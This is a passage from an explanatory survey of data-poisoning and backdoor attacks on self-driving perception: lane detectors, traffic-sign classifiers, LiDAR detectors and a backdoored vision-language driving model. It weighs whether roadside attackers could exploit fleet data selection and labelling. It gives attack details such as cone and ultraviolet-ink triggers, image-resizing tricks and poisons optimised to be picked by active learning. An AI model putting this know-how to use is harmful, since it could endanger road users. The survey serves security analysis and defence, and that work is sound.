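| SCNN | 1.2° | 22.3° | 24.6° |
| LaneATT | 0.9° | 24.6° | 25.4° |
| UltraFast | 0.8° | 15.8° | 20.8° |
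| PolyLaneNet | 3.1° | 23.4° | 24.6° |

Twenty images are 0.55% of the training set, and using five times as many made little difference. A car that held a course 23° off would be almost four metres to one side after ten metres of travel, more than the width of a typical lane. On the same 50 images without cones, the poisoned networks were as accurate as unpoisoned ones, with average errors below 3°.

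The paper's introduction also gives a success rate of about 96% with under 3% of the data poisoned. Han and colleagues don't say how large an angle counts as a success, and they argue that success rate is a poor measure for lane detection because two attacks with the same rate can push a car off course by very different amounts. Their results, which are all reported as angles, are therefore better evidence.

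A developer who compares annotations with images would catch a redrawn lane. The second variant leaves the annotations alone and exploits image resizing. Cameras record larger images than lane detectors accept, so the training software shrinks each one first. Some resizing methods use only a fraction of the pixels, and an attacker who controls the file can alter those pixels so that the large and small versions show different scenes.

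A person who inspects the full-size image sees a road bending right, no cones, and a lane correctly marked as bending right. After shrinking, the image shows a road bending left, with cones, but it keeps the annotation for a right-hand bend, so the network learns from a false label. Han and colleagues call this a clean-annotation attack, although the annotation is correct only for the full-size image.

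This variant used 100 left-hand and 100 right-hand bends. Average errors on images with cones ranged from 21° to 35°, depending on the network and the direction of the bend, and accuracy without cones again hardly changed. The attacker needs to know how the developer shrinks images, but this is a minor obstacle because 20 of the 21 open-source lane detectors examined used one of two common methods, and an attacker could add poisoned images for both.

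The group also put the backdoored networks into two real vehicles, a development car for Baidu's Apollo driving software and a small unmanned ground vehicle. With real cones in place, the ground vehicle mistook a right-hand bend for a left-hand one, turned left and hit the trees beside the road. The paper's pictures and videos of this prove that the backdoor can steer a vehicle, but the paper doesn't report how many runs succeeded.

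A roadside attacker would be even less able to carry out the variant that sounds stealthier, because it needs an image file that changes into a different road when it is shrunk, and no camera produces one. In the other variant, a passing camera can record real cones, and a labeller could conceivably draw the wrong lane beside them.

### Making the trigger look natural

Cones pasted into road images can look artificial. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025), by researchers at several universities and the Chinese car maker Changan, presents DBALD, a method that uses a diffusion model (a type of image generator) to paint mud or a cone into the scene. DBALD first finds the patch of road that most influences the detector's output, then puts the object there. The attacker has the training dataset, knows which detector the developer will use, and changes the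 lane labels to make lanes vanish, shift sideways or rotate.

With 10% of the training images poisoned, the mud trigger's average success rate was between 81% and 95% on TuSimple, depending on the detector, but only 67% to 76% on CULane, which has about 88,000 training images, many of them from busy city streets. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most three percentage points. The paper attributes the lower success rate on CULane to its more varied and cluttered scenes. If that is right, the attack should work even less well on recordings from a large customer fleet.

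These percentages differ from the usual attack success rate. For shifted and rotated lanes, they are calculated over lane points rather than images, so 70% does not necessarily mean that the attack worked on 70% of the images.

The mud's position mattered less than the elaborate method suggests. Placing the mud at random on the road during poisoning lowered the success rate by one to eight percentage points. This would suit a roadside attacker, who has little control over where an object appears in a passing car's image.

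The trigger was less effective as a real object. On 100 photographs of real cones, taken on closed roads by day and night, the rate for shifting the lane was 57%, compared with 74% for generated mud in the dataset's own images. Simulated rain, blur and partial obstruction reduced it further, to between 45% and 49%. The researchers attribute the drop to not having retrained the detector on any real cones.

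### Signs that change under ultraviolet light

Two groups used fluorescent ink instead of stickers, which stay visible on a sign until somebody removes them. The ink is transparent until an ultraviolet lamp shines on it. The two groups assumed that attackers had very different levels of access.

*FIGhost* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who trains the network and uploads it to a public platform, from which a developer downloads it. Because the attacker supplies a poisoned network rather than a poisoned dataset, the paper shows what a network can learn when the attacker controls all of its training. Yuan, Xu and colleagues edited both the pictures and the labels in a German and a Chinese traffic-sign dataset to hide a sign, make a blank sign read as a stop sign, or make one sign read as another.

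The researchers then photographed real signs marked with glowing ink from five metres away, collecting 104 test images. The attack succeeded on 94% to 100% of these images, depending on the network and the attack's goal. On ordinary signs, the average precision of the two object detectors fell by a mean of 0.14 percentage points. The attack was much weaker when the camera was more than 20 metres from the sign.

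In *FRBAT* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues assumed an attacker who can alter the training dataset but knows nothing about the network or how the developer trains it. This attacker is the more relevant one for a fleet data loop. They tested classifiers that identify the sign in a picture of a single sign. They blended simulated glowing patches into 5% of the training pictures and labeled all of those as one target sign. Averaged over four networks, the attack succeeded about 97% of the time on each of three national datasets, with no overall loss of accuracy on ordinary signs.

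The share of poisoned data that the attack needed varied widely between datasets. With 1% of the data poisoned, the attack's success rate against one network was 91% on German signs, 73% on Chinese signs and only 9% on Belgian signs. With 5% poisoned, it was at least 94% on all three. Wu and colleagues point out that the German dataset is much larger than the Belgian one, so 1% of it is many more pictures. This suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters as well as their share.

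Outdoors, ambient light was the main limit. At night the attack mostly worked at up to four metres, though at that distance its success rate fell to 50% at one of the steepest angles. In daytime it worked at one and two metres, but at three the glow was no longer clearly visible. A car has to recognise a stop sign from much further away to brake in time. Yuan and colleagues achieved a longer range, but their main tests were at 1,000 lux, and direct sunlight can be up to a hundred times brighter.

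Fluorescent ink would also be a poor way to plant a backdoor from the roadside. While the ink is dormant, passing cars record an ordinary sign, so the trigger doesn't appear in the training data. The attacker would have to light the sign whenever a fleet car passed, for weeks, which defeats the purpose of an invisible trigger.

### Correct labels and computed pixels

In the earlier experiment with faces, correctly labelled pictures of the trigger usually had no effect, while computed changes to the pictures worked. The same research group has since extended the work to animals in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (Dao, Doan and Wong, 2026), which compares several ways of planting the same trigger. None of this work concerns driving, but the comparison isolates what makes a model learn a backdoor.

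With the tennis-ball trigger, the attacker wants a network that recognises cats to label a cat next to a tennis ball as a koala. The attacker could add correctly labelled pictures of koalas with tennis balls, or real photographs of cats with tennis balls falsely labelled "koala". The attacker could also slightly change the pixels in pictures of koalas without tennis balls and label them correctly. The table gives success rates on real photographs when the developer retrains the whole network. The poisoned pictures numbered between 26 and 30, under 0.3% of the dataset.

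| Poisoned training pictures | Sunglasses (faces) | Tennis ball (animals) | Phone (animals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger visible, labels correct | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Real photographs of the trigger, labels false | 99.5% | 73.0% | 56.4% |
| No trigger visible, labels correct, pixels altered | 99.1% | 75.3% | 61.5% |

The bottom row works because training responds to how a picture pushes the weights and not to what a person sees in it. Let $g_{\text{false}}$ be the push from the falsely labelled cats and $g_{\text{poison}}$ the push from the altered koalas. In the most successful version, the attacker looks for pixel changes that make the two point the same way, by minimising

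$$1-\frac{g_{\text{poison}}\cdot g_{\text{false}}}{\lVert g_{\text{poison}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{false}}\rVert}$$

This is zero when the two pushes have the same direction. The network then learns roughly what it would have learned from the false labels, although every label is correct. Each pixel may change by at most 16 steps out of 255. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than two percentage points.

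When the attacker prepared the changes on one type of network and the developer trained another, success was almost always below 3%. Preparing them on four types at once raised it to between 37% and 94%. The bigger problem for an attacker who can only alter the scene is that the changes are tiny, exactly computed adjustments to files. "Physical" in the paper's title refers to the sunglasses and tennis balls used at test time.

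For the roadside route, the first two rows matter more. An attacker who controls only the scene, and whose recordings are labelled correctly, is in the position of the top row, where the attack failed. (For the animals, Dao and colleagues had no real photographs for that row and pasted the ball or phone in digitally, but the attack still failed.) In the middle row, the attack worked with unedited photographs and wrong labels, so an attacker who could get a developer to mislabel a few dozen recordings would not need to edit any files.

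### How a physical object changes a point cloud

A LiDAR records each laser echo as a point with three coordinates and an intensity, which is the strength of the returning light. One sweep produces a long list of these points, called a point cloud. A parked car appears in it as a car-shaped cluster, with points missing on the side the laser could not reach.

If someone ties a cardboard box to the roof of that car, pulses that hit the box come back early and form a new cluster of points above the roof. Those pulses no longer reach the wall behind the car, so a patch of the wall disappears from the scan. The other points stay where they were. An image editor can repaint any pixel, but someone would have to change a car door physically to move or delete its points. The first group to attack LiDAR detectors with a backdoor therefore only added points.

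The size of the new cluster depends strongly on distance. For a flat object of width $w$ and height $h$ at distance $d$, the number of points is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{s\,w}{d}\cdot\frac{s\,h}{d} = \frac{s^2\,w\,h}{d^2}$$

where $s$ depends on how closely the sensor spaces its pulses. A panel that returns 100 points at ten metres returns about 25 at twenty metres and four at fifty. A small trigger therefore almost disappears at the distances where a fast car has to start braking.

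The material also affects how much of the pulse returns. A shiny surface reflects most of the pulse away from the sensor unless it faces the sensor squarely. A matt, pale surface scatters the pulse in many directions, so some of it returns from almost any angle. Two panels of the same size and shape can therefore look alike to a person but produce quite different LiDAR returns.

### Backdoors in LiDAR networks

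*Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) describes a situation close to a fleet data loop. Developers save money by collecting point clouds from the users of self-driving cars, and one of those users is the attacker. The paper also assumes that users usually draw the boxes around objects themselves, and the attacker edits both the point clouds and the boxes before uploading them. In the loops that car makers describe, however, the developer does the labelling.

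Zhang and colleagues tried to make a detector miss any car that carried a certain object on its roof. They took scans from KITTI, a public driving dataset, added the points that such an object would produce, and deleted the boxes around the affected cars. The detector trained on these scans and 3,187 clean ones. When 14% of the training scans were poisoned and the object was a ball of 0.4-metre radius, the detector missed 92% of the cars that carried it. With 2% poisoned, the success rate was still above 50%. For cars without the object, the detection rate fell by less than ten percentage points, though a drop close to ten would worry most developers.

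A car without a box is easy to notice when someone inspects the scan, so the group devised a second version. It leaves the real cars and their boxes unchanged and adds unboxed clusters of points, each with the trigger attached, that resemble a car to the network but not to a person. Participants in an online survey correctly identified the fake cars in only 13.5% of observations. With 14% of scans poisoned, this version made the network miss 75% of real cars that carried the trigger.

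The labels in this second version are arguably correct, since there is no car where the fake cluster sits. A real object that produced such a cluster would also correctly get no box, so this is the one LiDAR attack here that a scene-only attacker could in principle copy. The group, however, computed the clusters point by point, using their own network of the same type as the one under attack, and inserted them into the scans digitally. Nobody seems to have tested whether a solid object could have the same effect from the angles and distances at which cars pass it.

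The test on real vehicles was thorough by this field's standards. A car with a roof-mounted LiDAR drove towards a parked saloon from 30 metres to 5 metres, from several directions. With a cargo bag on the saloon's roof, the two versions of the backdoored network missed the saloon in 96% and 94% of 187 scans. When the saloon was moving, they missed it in 95% and 93% of scans. The tests used only one target car and one sensor, and many of the scans must have been nearly identical, so the percentages are less certain than they look.

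Other loads also triggered the backdoor. A cardboard box in place of the cargo bag still hid the saloon in 76% and 68% of scans, and a suitcase did so in 76% and 65%. Zhang and colleagues present this as robustness, because the attacker doesn't need the exact object. But it also makes the attack easier to detect, since many ordinary cars carry luggage on the roof and the developer would soon notice a network that missed them.

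For their 2026 paper *MOBA*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues wanted a trigger small enough to pass for an ordinary car sticker. They chose a surface material that gives a thin panel a strong echo, simulated the points a LiDAR would record from it, and added those points to KITTI scans. They also changed the labels, either shrinking the target car's box or removing it. They assumed an attacker who poisons a public dataset and has no access to the developer's network.

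The trigger was tested on about 500 real recordings from a LiDAR and a camera. When the aim was to make cars vanish, 95% of the boxes disappeared on one of the LiDAR networks tested. When the aim was to shrink the boxes, they shrank by 90% to 94% on three LiDAR networks. They shrank by 96% on a network that combines LiDAR with a camera, even though the poisoned training data had altered only the point clouds, so the second sensor did not help in this case. The share of training data that was poisoned is not given, so these results are hard to compare with the others.

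The rate depended heavily on the material. It was 96% with the preferred coating, 78% with copper, 37% with aluminium and roughly 50% with paper versions of the same sign. Careful simulation mattered less, as the rate was still 92% when the simulated points had random intensities during training.

Chaturvedi and colleagues also rebuilt the 2022 attack with their small sign in place of the rooftop object, and it reached only 34% to 43%. A bulky load returns far more points than a flat sign, so this is consistent with the original result, but it shows that the earlier success depended heavily on the object's size.

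### Does augmentation clean poisoned point clouds?

Developers usually enlarge a driving dataset with altered or artificial copies of the recordings before training on it, a practice called data augmentation. Some earlier studies of images suggested that this weakens poisoning attacks. The reasoning is that artificial examples reproduce what most of the data have in common, and most of the data are clean.

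Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues reported the opposite in *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud* (July 2026). They trained a classifier to distinguish two kinds of object, using 3,000 computer-designed shapes from the ModelNet collection. To poison the data, they removed a random half of the points from some examples of one kind and left the labels correct. In one arm, the classifier trained directly on these shapes. In the other, a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce new examples resembling its training data, trained on the poisoned shapes first, and the classifier then trained on its output.

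With 40% poisoning, the attack success rate was 17.6% with augmentation and 5.8% without it. With 10% poisoning, the rates were 6.4% with augmentation and 1.2% without it. These rates look small because the paper divides extra misses by all test objects, including the half that belonged to the other kind and could not count as misses. On 600 test objects, 17.6% is about 106 extra misses among the 300 that could count, or 35%. The 5.8% rate corresponds to about 12% of those 300.

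The likely explanation is that a generator trained on a mix of intact and damaged shapes passes some of the damage on to everything it makes. Without the generator, most shapes stay intact. Lazrag and colleagues similarly say that augmentation strengthens features that clean and poisoned examples share.

The experiment differs greatly from a fleet data loop. It used single designed objects with no road around them, and it poisoned a larger share of the data than a roadside attacker could. Because the attack had no trigger, it only made the classifier worse overall, which a developer would notice. The experiment also tested only one kind of augmentation. Rotating, shifting or cropping recordings is far more common and may have a different effect. Zhang and colleagues found that their rooftop backdoor reached only 63% on the VoxelNet network, against 83% on another, and suspected that VoxelNet's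 augmentation was the reason. The first experiment does show that developers can't assume generated data will be cleaner than the recordings it is based on. This matters more as they train on more synthetic scenes.

### Vision-language driving models

Some experimental driving systems decide what the car should do next using a vision-language model, which takes images and answers questions about them in words. In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained one to recommend sudden acceleration when a pedestrian held a red balloon, with a success rate of 92%. They used software to add the balloon to training images and rewrite the model's answers. The attacker supplies the finished model and has full access to its weights, as in *FIGhost*, where two vision-language models were about as vulnerable as the ordinary detectors.

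### Which of these attacks could start at the roadside?

Most of these papers call their attacks physical, but the real cones, cargo bags and glowing signs appeared only after training, to trigger the backdoor. Han and colleagues trained a vehicle's network on pictures into which they had pasted cones, then stood real cones in front of the vehicle. The table separates planting the backdoor from triggering it.

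| Attack | Edited images or point clouds? | Edited labels? | Only objects in the scene? | Real objects at test time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, altered annotations | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Han and colleagues, unaltered annotations | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yuan and colleagues | Yes, and controlled training | Yes | No | Yes |
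| Wu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dao and colleagues, altered pixels | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues, deleted boxes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues, fake cars | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lazrag and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No trigger |
| Ni and colleagues | Yes, and controlled training | Yes, the model's answers | No | Yes |

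Only Bait and Switch would have a "yes" in the fourth column, and it took place in a simulator. The other attacks that left the labels alone were no easier to carry out from the roadside, because the attackers compensated by editing the recordings more elaborately.

The results on triggering a backdoor carry over best to customer fleets. Once a network has learned to react to an object, however the backdoor was planted, the physical object can trigger it from a range of distances and angles, and a rough lookalike often works too. The results for lanes and LiDAR are more convincing than those for fluorescent signs, which depended on short distances and dim light.

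A scene-only attacker would have one advantage, because a car that records a real cone captures the right shadows, reflections and point density without anyone simulating them. Much of the effort in these papers goes into making a digital trigger resemble the real object closely enough, and the drop to 57% for real cones shows the effect of a poor match.

The small amounts of poison in these experiments carry over much less well to customer fleets. Twenty lane images and thirty animal photographs were enough because the labels were false, either at full size or only after the image was scaled down, or because someone had computed the pixels to imitate the effect of false labels. The training sets were also tiny, and no developer filtered them. In a collection of a million clips, an attacker would need to poison 5,500 if the 0.55% share from the lane experiment matters, but might need only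 20 if the number of examples matters. The estimate of 360 clips from three junctions lies between the two, and none of these experiments was designed to test whether the share or the number matters.

So an attacker who can only alter the scene has the best chance if the developer's own labelling process produces the false label. If an automatic labeller regularly drew the lane wrongly beside two oddly placed cones, or missed cars with a certain load on the roof, unaltered recordings would become the kind of poisoned examples that worked in these experiments. The labeller would have to make the same mistake often enough for the attack to work, and any checks by people or other software would have to miss it.

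## Do data selection and labelling remove poisoned examples or let more in?

Data selection and labelling can remove poisoned examples or let more in. Honest human labelling removes the wrong labels that most successful attacks depended on, and limits on repeated scenes reduce how much data one junction can contribute. But the methods developers use to find unusual scenes can favour scenes that contain a planted object, which an automatic labeller can then label wrongly. Researchers have measured how selection affects poisoned data only with small images and digital edits, so any conclusion about roads is an inference from those results.

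### How developers choose what to label

Fleets record far more than anyone can label. In active learning, the current network's own outputs decide which new recordings people label next, and the usual criterion is uncertainty. A classifier gives each of $K$ possible answers a probability $p_k$. Entropy measures how evenly it spreads them:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability, and reaches its maximum of $\ln K$ when all answers are equally likely. Two simpler measures are the margin, which is the gap between the two most likely answers, and least confidence, which looks only at the most likely one. Here is how they would score two imaginary signs, if the possible answers were "stop", "speed limit" and "other":

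| Sign | Probabilities | Entropy | Margin | 1 minus top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop sign | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Stop sign half covered in stickers | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 1.08 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

All three measures would select the second sign.

Street scenes are harder to score because they contain many objects, each with a position as well as a type. *Streamlining the Development of Active Learning Methods in Real-World Object Detection* (2025) uses three driving datasets and scores each image by running the detector ten times with a random 5% of its units switched off and measuring how much the outputs vary. It then selects the images with the highest scores.

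Other methods select rare scenes. The pipeline that Abbaspour and colleagues describe extracts outliers from the collected data, along with scenes that the dataset requires but lacks. A scene can count as rare even if the network's predictions for it have high confidence.

A third approach is to find difficult scenes by looking for disagreements between two perception systems. The robotaxi company Motional does this by comparing the system in the car with a larger one that it runs afterwards in the cloud (*Technically Speaking*, 2021). If a pedestrian walks behind a tree, the car's system may lose track of them. The cloud system has the whole recording, so it detects the pedestrian before and after the tree and infers that they were there all along.

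*DriveFoundry* (2026), by the electric-car maker Xiaomi EV, uses verified failures of its driving model to decide which cases need new or corrected labels. An attacker would find this harder to exploit, because the planted object would have to cause a failure that somebody then confirms.

### Why unusual objects get through

*Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of attacks and defences, warns that choosing the most uncertain examples "plays right into the adversary's hands". Examples that an attacker adds will often be selected if the current classifier is uncertain about them.

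Selection by uncertainty also favours the poisoned examples that would change the network most. The network already gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 for the stickered speed-limit sign in the earlier example, so that sign would rank near the bottom. A sign of an unfamiliar design, with a probability of 0.4, would rank much higher. Its push on the network during training would be 60 times as large, because its probability falls short of 1 by 0.6 rather than 0.01. If this carries over to roads, selection would discard many of a roadside attacker's weakest examples and leave the stronger ones among fewer competing examples.

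*Adversarial Learning* (2017) examines an earlier attack on data selection that added one highly uncertain example in each round of labelling. The attacker knew the classifier's exact decision rule and relied on the labeller getting the added examples wrong. The paper shows that an attacker could lower accuracy even without any mislabelling. It also proposes mixing several selection rules as a defence, so that uncertain examples take up less of the labelling budget.

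### ALA: poisons designed to look uncertain

*Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes ALA, a clean-label backdoor attack that makes correctly labelled poisoned examples look uncertain so that the developer selects them.

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. The researchers trained a classifier, then blurred or otherwise degraded a pool of new pictures until the classifier got them wrong, to imitate a deployed network in unfamiliar conditions. Over ten rounds, the developer selected a total of 10% of the pool, gave those pictures their true labels and continued training the classifier.

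The attacker had full access to the network's weights and could edit 0.5% of the pool before selection. ALA chose pictures of the target class that already had high entropy and overlaid a faint wave pattern as the trigger. It then searched for small changes in noise, blur and brightness that raised the entropy further. The table compares the poisoned pictures before and after this search.

| Selection rule | Unoptimised poisons selected | Optimised poisons selected | Attack success, unoptimised | Attack success, optimised |
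|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.6% | 8.6% | 14.6% | 16.4% |
| Entropy | 29.1% | 89.4% | 29.7% | 43.7% |
| Margin | 14.6% | 35.5% | 21.0% | 30.0% |
| Least confidence | 28.5% | 95.8% | 27.1% | 48.2% |

Even the unoptimised poisons did well under entropy selection, partly because the attacker had started from uncertain pictures. Optimisation tripled the share selected but raised attack success by only about half. When the researchers forced every poison into the first round of training, the success rate was 46.0%, so the entropy result of 43.7% was already close to what this trigger could achieve. (Least confidence slightly exceeded this supposed upper bound, presumably through chance variation between runs.)

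Poisoned examples that were selected for training did not always produce a working backdoor. In one comparison, a different clean-label trigger stayed at a success rate of about 10% even when all its poisons entered training at once. That trigger probably had no effect, since Zhi and colleagues appear to count test pictures that already belong to the target class, which are one in ten. If so, the 16.4% under random selection also overstates the backdoor's strength. The highest success rate in any of their tests was 94%.

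The attack would also be hard to notice from the network's overall performance, because accuracy on clean pictures did not drop. But ALA's three datasets contain clothing, everyday objects and house numbers, and every poison was a digital edit. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with driving scenes, let alone with physical objects photographed by a car.

### How much selection can concentrate the poison

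ALA's selection rates translate directly into a poisoned share. If $P$ is the number of poisons in the pool, $r$ the fraction of them that the developer selects and $B$ the labelling budget, the poisoned share of the newly labelled data is

$$\frac{rP}{B}$$

In a pool of 10,000 pictures, 0.5% is 50 poisons. With a budget of 1,000 and entropy selection of optimised poisons, the developer labels about 45 of them:

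$$\frac{0.894 \times 50}{1000} \approx 4.5\%$$

So the poisoned share rises from 0.5% to about 4.5%. It would rise to 1.5% if the poisons were not optimised, and stay at 0.5% if the selection rule were neutral.

The factor cannot exceed $N/B$, where $N$ is the size of the pool, because an attacker can at most have every poison selected. Here the limit is ten. Hyundai regards only about 1% of driving data as worth learning from, so its limit would be about a hundred. An attacker who gets past the filter therefore gains more when the developer is more selective.

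In the earlier roadside estimate, a developer who kept one upload in twelve would retain 30 of the 360 planted clips. If selection favoured those clips as strongly as it favoured ALA's optimised poisons, the developer would retain 322, nearly eleven times as many but still only 0.032% of the million clips kept. That figure is optimistic for the attacker, who could not optimise anything.

Older training data then dilutes the poison again. If a developer merges the 1,000 newly labelled pictures with 100,000 clean ones, 45 poisoned pictures make up only 0.04% of the total. Smaller updates dilute the poison less, so the size of each update matters as well as the size of the developer's whole collection. *DriveFoundry* trains on new corrections together with a sample of earlier data, which helps preserve what the model already does well. If we assume that this sample also contains 1,000 clean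 pictures, the poisoned share is 2.2%.

### What the attacker would need to know

ALA lost its advantage when the attacker lacked access to the network. Zhi and colleagues prepared poisons on one network and tested them on others with a different design or only a different random starting point. The poisons' selection rate and attack success fell to about the level of random selection, and common techniques for making attacks transfer did not help. Networks differed in which pictures had high entropy, even when their accuracy was similar.

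A scene-only attacker has no such access. There are two attacks that required less knowledge, but neither fits a roadside attacker well.

The first applies when a developer uses a public, pretrained network to turn pictures into lists of numbers, and trains only a small classifier on top. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning*, Müller and Böttinger (2021) assumed that the attacker knew the pretrained network but not the classifier or the selection rule. They altered pictures of different things so that the network turned them all into nearly the same numbers. Honest annotators labelled each picture by what it showed, so the classifier received conflicting labels for nearly identical inputs and remained uncertain about them.

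In one test, the developer's system selected all 500 poisoned pictures, even though clean pictures outnumbered them eight to one. Random selection would have taken 12.6% of the poisoned pictures. The classifier's accuracy fell from 86% to 34%. A developer would notice this damage, because the attack ruins the network rather than planting a backdoor. Retraining the public network together with the classifier completely removed the attack's effect. Müller and Böttinger consider this defence unsatisfactory when labelled data is scarce, but a car maker with a large labelled collection could probably use it.

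The second attack uses trial and error instead of knowledge of the weights. In *Double-Cross Attacks* (Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher, 2021), the attacker submits pictures to the victim's network and sees its answers. The attacker uses up to about 520,000 such queries to train a generator to produce faint triggers that make pictures likely to be selected. Attack success averaged 68% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could see the network's answers but not its confidence. A roadside attacker who owned the right car could test an object by driving past it and watching the dashboard, but half a million such tests would be impractical.

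*Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning* (Mendez, 2025) compared poisoning pictures before the system selects them with poisoning them afterwards. Poisoning after selection consistently worked better, even with little poison, but it requires control over the selected pictures, which outsiders rarely have. Attackers who place something at the roadside poison pictures before selection, so they are using the weaker attack.

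An object can be unusual without any computation to design it. If a developer's dataset contains no traffic light in a wicker frame, many different networks might be uncertain about one. This is plausible, but the differences that Zhi and colleagues found between networks are a reason not to assume it. Nobody seems to have measured how often several developers' systems select the same physical object.

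### Limits on repeated scenes

Most developers do not need hundreds of recordings of the same corner, and several ordinary measures reduce the number. None of these measures was designed to stop poisoning, and their effect on it is untested.

Upload limits are the weakest of these because they apply to each car separately. The Tesla patent's option of asking nearby cars for more images of the same place would help the attacker. Under a limit on total volume, however, clips of a planted object that looks ordinary would be passed over for stranger scenes.

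Removing near-duplicates should catch more poisoned examples. One method uses a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that changes little when the picture changes little. Abbaspour and colleagues describe using it to find images that appear in both the training and the test data, but it can also find repeats within the training data. A small sticker would barely alter the fingerprint of a whole street scene, so if the dataset already contained the same view without the sticker, the filter might discard the new picture as a repeat. But two cars that pass the same sign at noon and at night produce very different pictures, and the filter could keep both.

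Balancing by place puts a firmer limit on the attacker. If a developer keeps at most $c$ clips from any location and the attacker has planted objects at $J$ junctions, the number of planted clips cannot exceed

$$J \times c$$

A limit of ten clips per location would cut the 360 clips from three junctions to 30, however uncertain or rare they look. To get 360 clips into the dataset, the attacker would need to place objects at 36 junctions, which would take more work and give people more chances to notice.

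It is unclear how many developers apply such a limit. Abbaspour and colleagues report that nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two widely used driving datasets, revisit the same places in their training, validation and test data, which inflated the scores of networks that build maps. Keeping each place in only one of the three sets fixes this. It would also help against a planted object, because a network that has learned a false clue from one junction will score well if the same clue appears in the validation data.

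Selection by uncertainty can limit how many poisoned examples get in, because once a network has trained on a few labelled examples of a strange object, it should be less uncertain about the next one. In ALA, the developer made nearly all its selections of optimised poisons in the first of ten rounds. Zhi and colleagues suggest that the first round of training changed the network enough to make it less uncertain about the remaining poisons. Roadside recordings arrive over weeks, so if the developer retrains the network in the meantime, it may no longer be uncertain enough about the later recordings for them to be selected.

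### What honest annotators can and cannot stop

An honest, careful annotator defeats any attack that depends on a wrong label passing inspection, such as the redrawn lane boundaries and deleted boxes in the lane and LiDAR experiments. Correcting labels does not stop an attack that relies on a false correlation, such as the one between billboards and traffic lights in Bait and Switch.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested whether human labelling removes poisoned examples. They sent 1,000 pictures, some with triggers, to workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform and collected three labels for each. Pictures with triggers received the label the attacker wanted, which was the true one, 98.1% of the time, while clean pictures were labelled correctly 99.1% of the time. The platform's guidelines did not mention tampering, so the workers had not been asked to look for it.

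Their triggers were faint noise, which people easily miss. Stickers, cones and billboards are visible, so an annotator could label a sign correctly and still report that something about it looks odd. A "possible tampering" button would be very easy to add, but it is unclear whether annotators would use it sensibly after their hundredth dirty or graffiti-covered sign of the day.

Human labels also contain honest mistakes. *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information* (2026) used a vision-language model to estimate vehicles' dimensions from images. In a few of the cases where the model and the human labels differed most, the human label was the less accurate one, including for partly hidden vehicles. Scattered errors like these are of little use to an attacker, who needs the same error repeated many times.

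The larger problem with human labelling is the price. Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection*, estimated the cost of drawing boxes around the 1.29 million objects in the training images of BDD, a driving dataset. At seven seconds a box, people would need about 2,500 hours, and an annotation service would charge about $46,000. A general-purpose vision-language model drew the boxes in under 20 minutes for 29 cents.

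### When automatic labels help

An automatic labeller can have several advantages over the network in the car. Motional uses larger networks in the cloud, where they don't have to produce results within milliseconds. These networks can combine many LiDAR sweeps into a denser picture and use later parts of the recording. If two distant lights could be an approaching car or a pair of streetlamps, the system checks what they turned out to be a few seconds later.

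These advantages should defeat many planted objects. For example, if someone painted a life-size cyclist on the side of a parked van, a single camera image might fool a detector. But LiDAR would show a flat panel, and later frames would show that the cyclist never moves relative to the van. The labeller could then correctly label the painting as part of the van, which would help the developer fix a weakness in the detector.

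Extra sensors and later frames help determine an object's shape, distance and movement, but they help less with what it means. A sticker on a sign is still there when the car gets closer, and LiDAR measures mainly the shape of the panel. If a labeller misreads the altered sign from five metres away, more data of the same kind may not correct the label.

The type of label therefore matters. *Creating Impactful Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2026) describes how the KITScenes dataset was labelled. Software proposed labels for traffic signs and people verified them. People labelled the lanes in detailed maps by hand, with software support, because reliable automatic labelling of maps "remains an open problem". However, KITScenes is a research dataset built for evaluation, and a car maker with millions of clips may not check its labels as thoroughly.

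### How often automatic labels are wrong

Griffin and colleagues compared automatic labels with human ones by their $F_1$ score. If $TP$ is the number of correct boxes, $FP$ the number of false ones and $FN$ the number of objects missed, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

The best score, out of a possible 1, was 0.785 on everyday web images but only 0.499 on BDD's driving scenes. At a score of 0.5, false boxes and missed objects together are twice as numerous as correct boxes. The models were general-purpose and had not been adapted to driving, so a car maker's own labeller should do much better. Still, the drop shows that a model that labels ordinary pictures well may not label road scenes well.

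Developers can also set the labeller to keep only boxes with high confidence scores. Griffin and colleagues caution against high thresholds because they leave too many objects unlabelled. Judging by the LiDAR attack with deleted boxes, this could also be a security problem. If an odd load on a car's roof lowers the confidence score and the threshold removes the car's box, the training data contains the same kind of false example, even though nobody has edited a file.

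Consistent labelling errors are more useful to an attacker than frequent ones. According to *AutoVDC* (2025), which uses vision-language models to find annotation errors in driving data, automatic labelling often introduces systemic biases. A model that misreads signs with a particular sticker could mislabel most pictures of them in the same way, whereas a tired human annotator might mislabel one and get the next fifty right.

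### Poisoning unlabelled data

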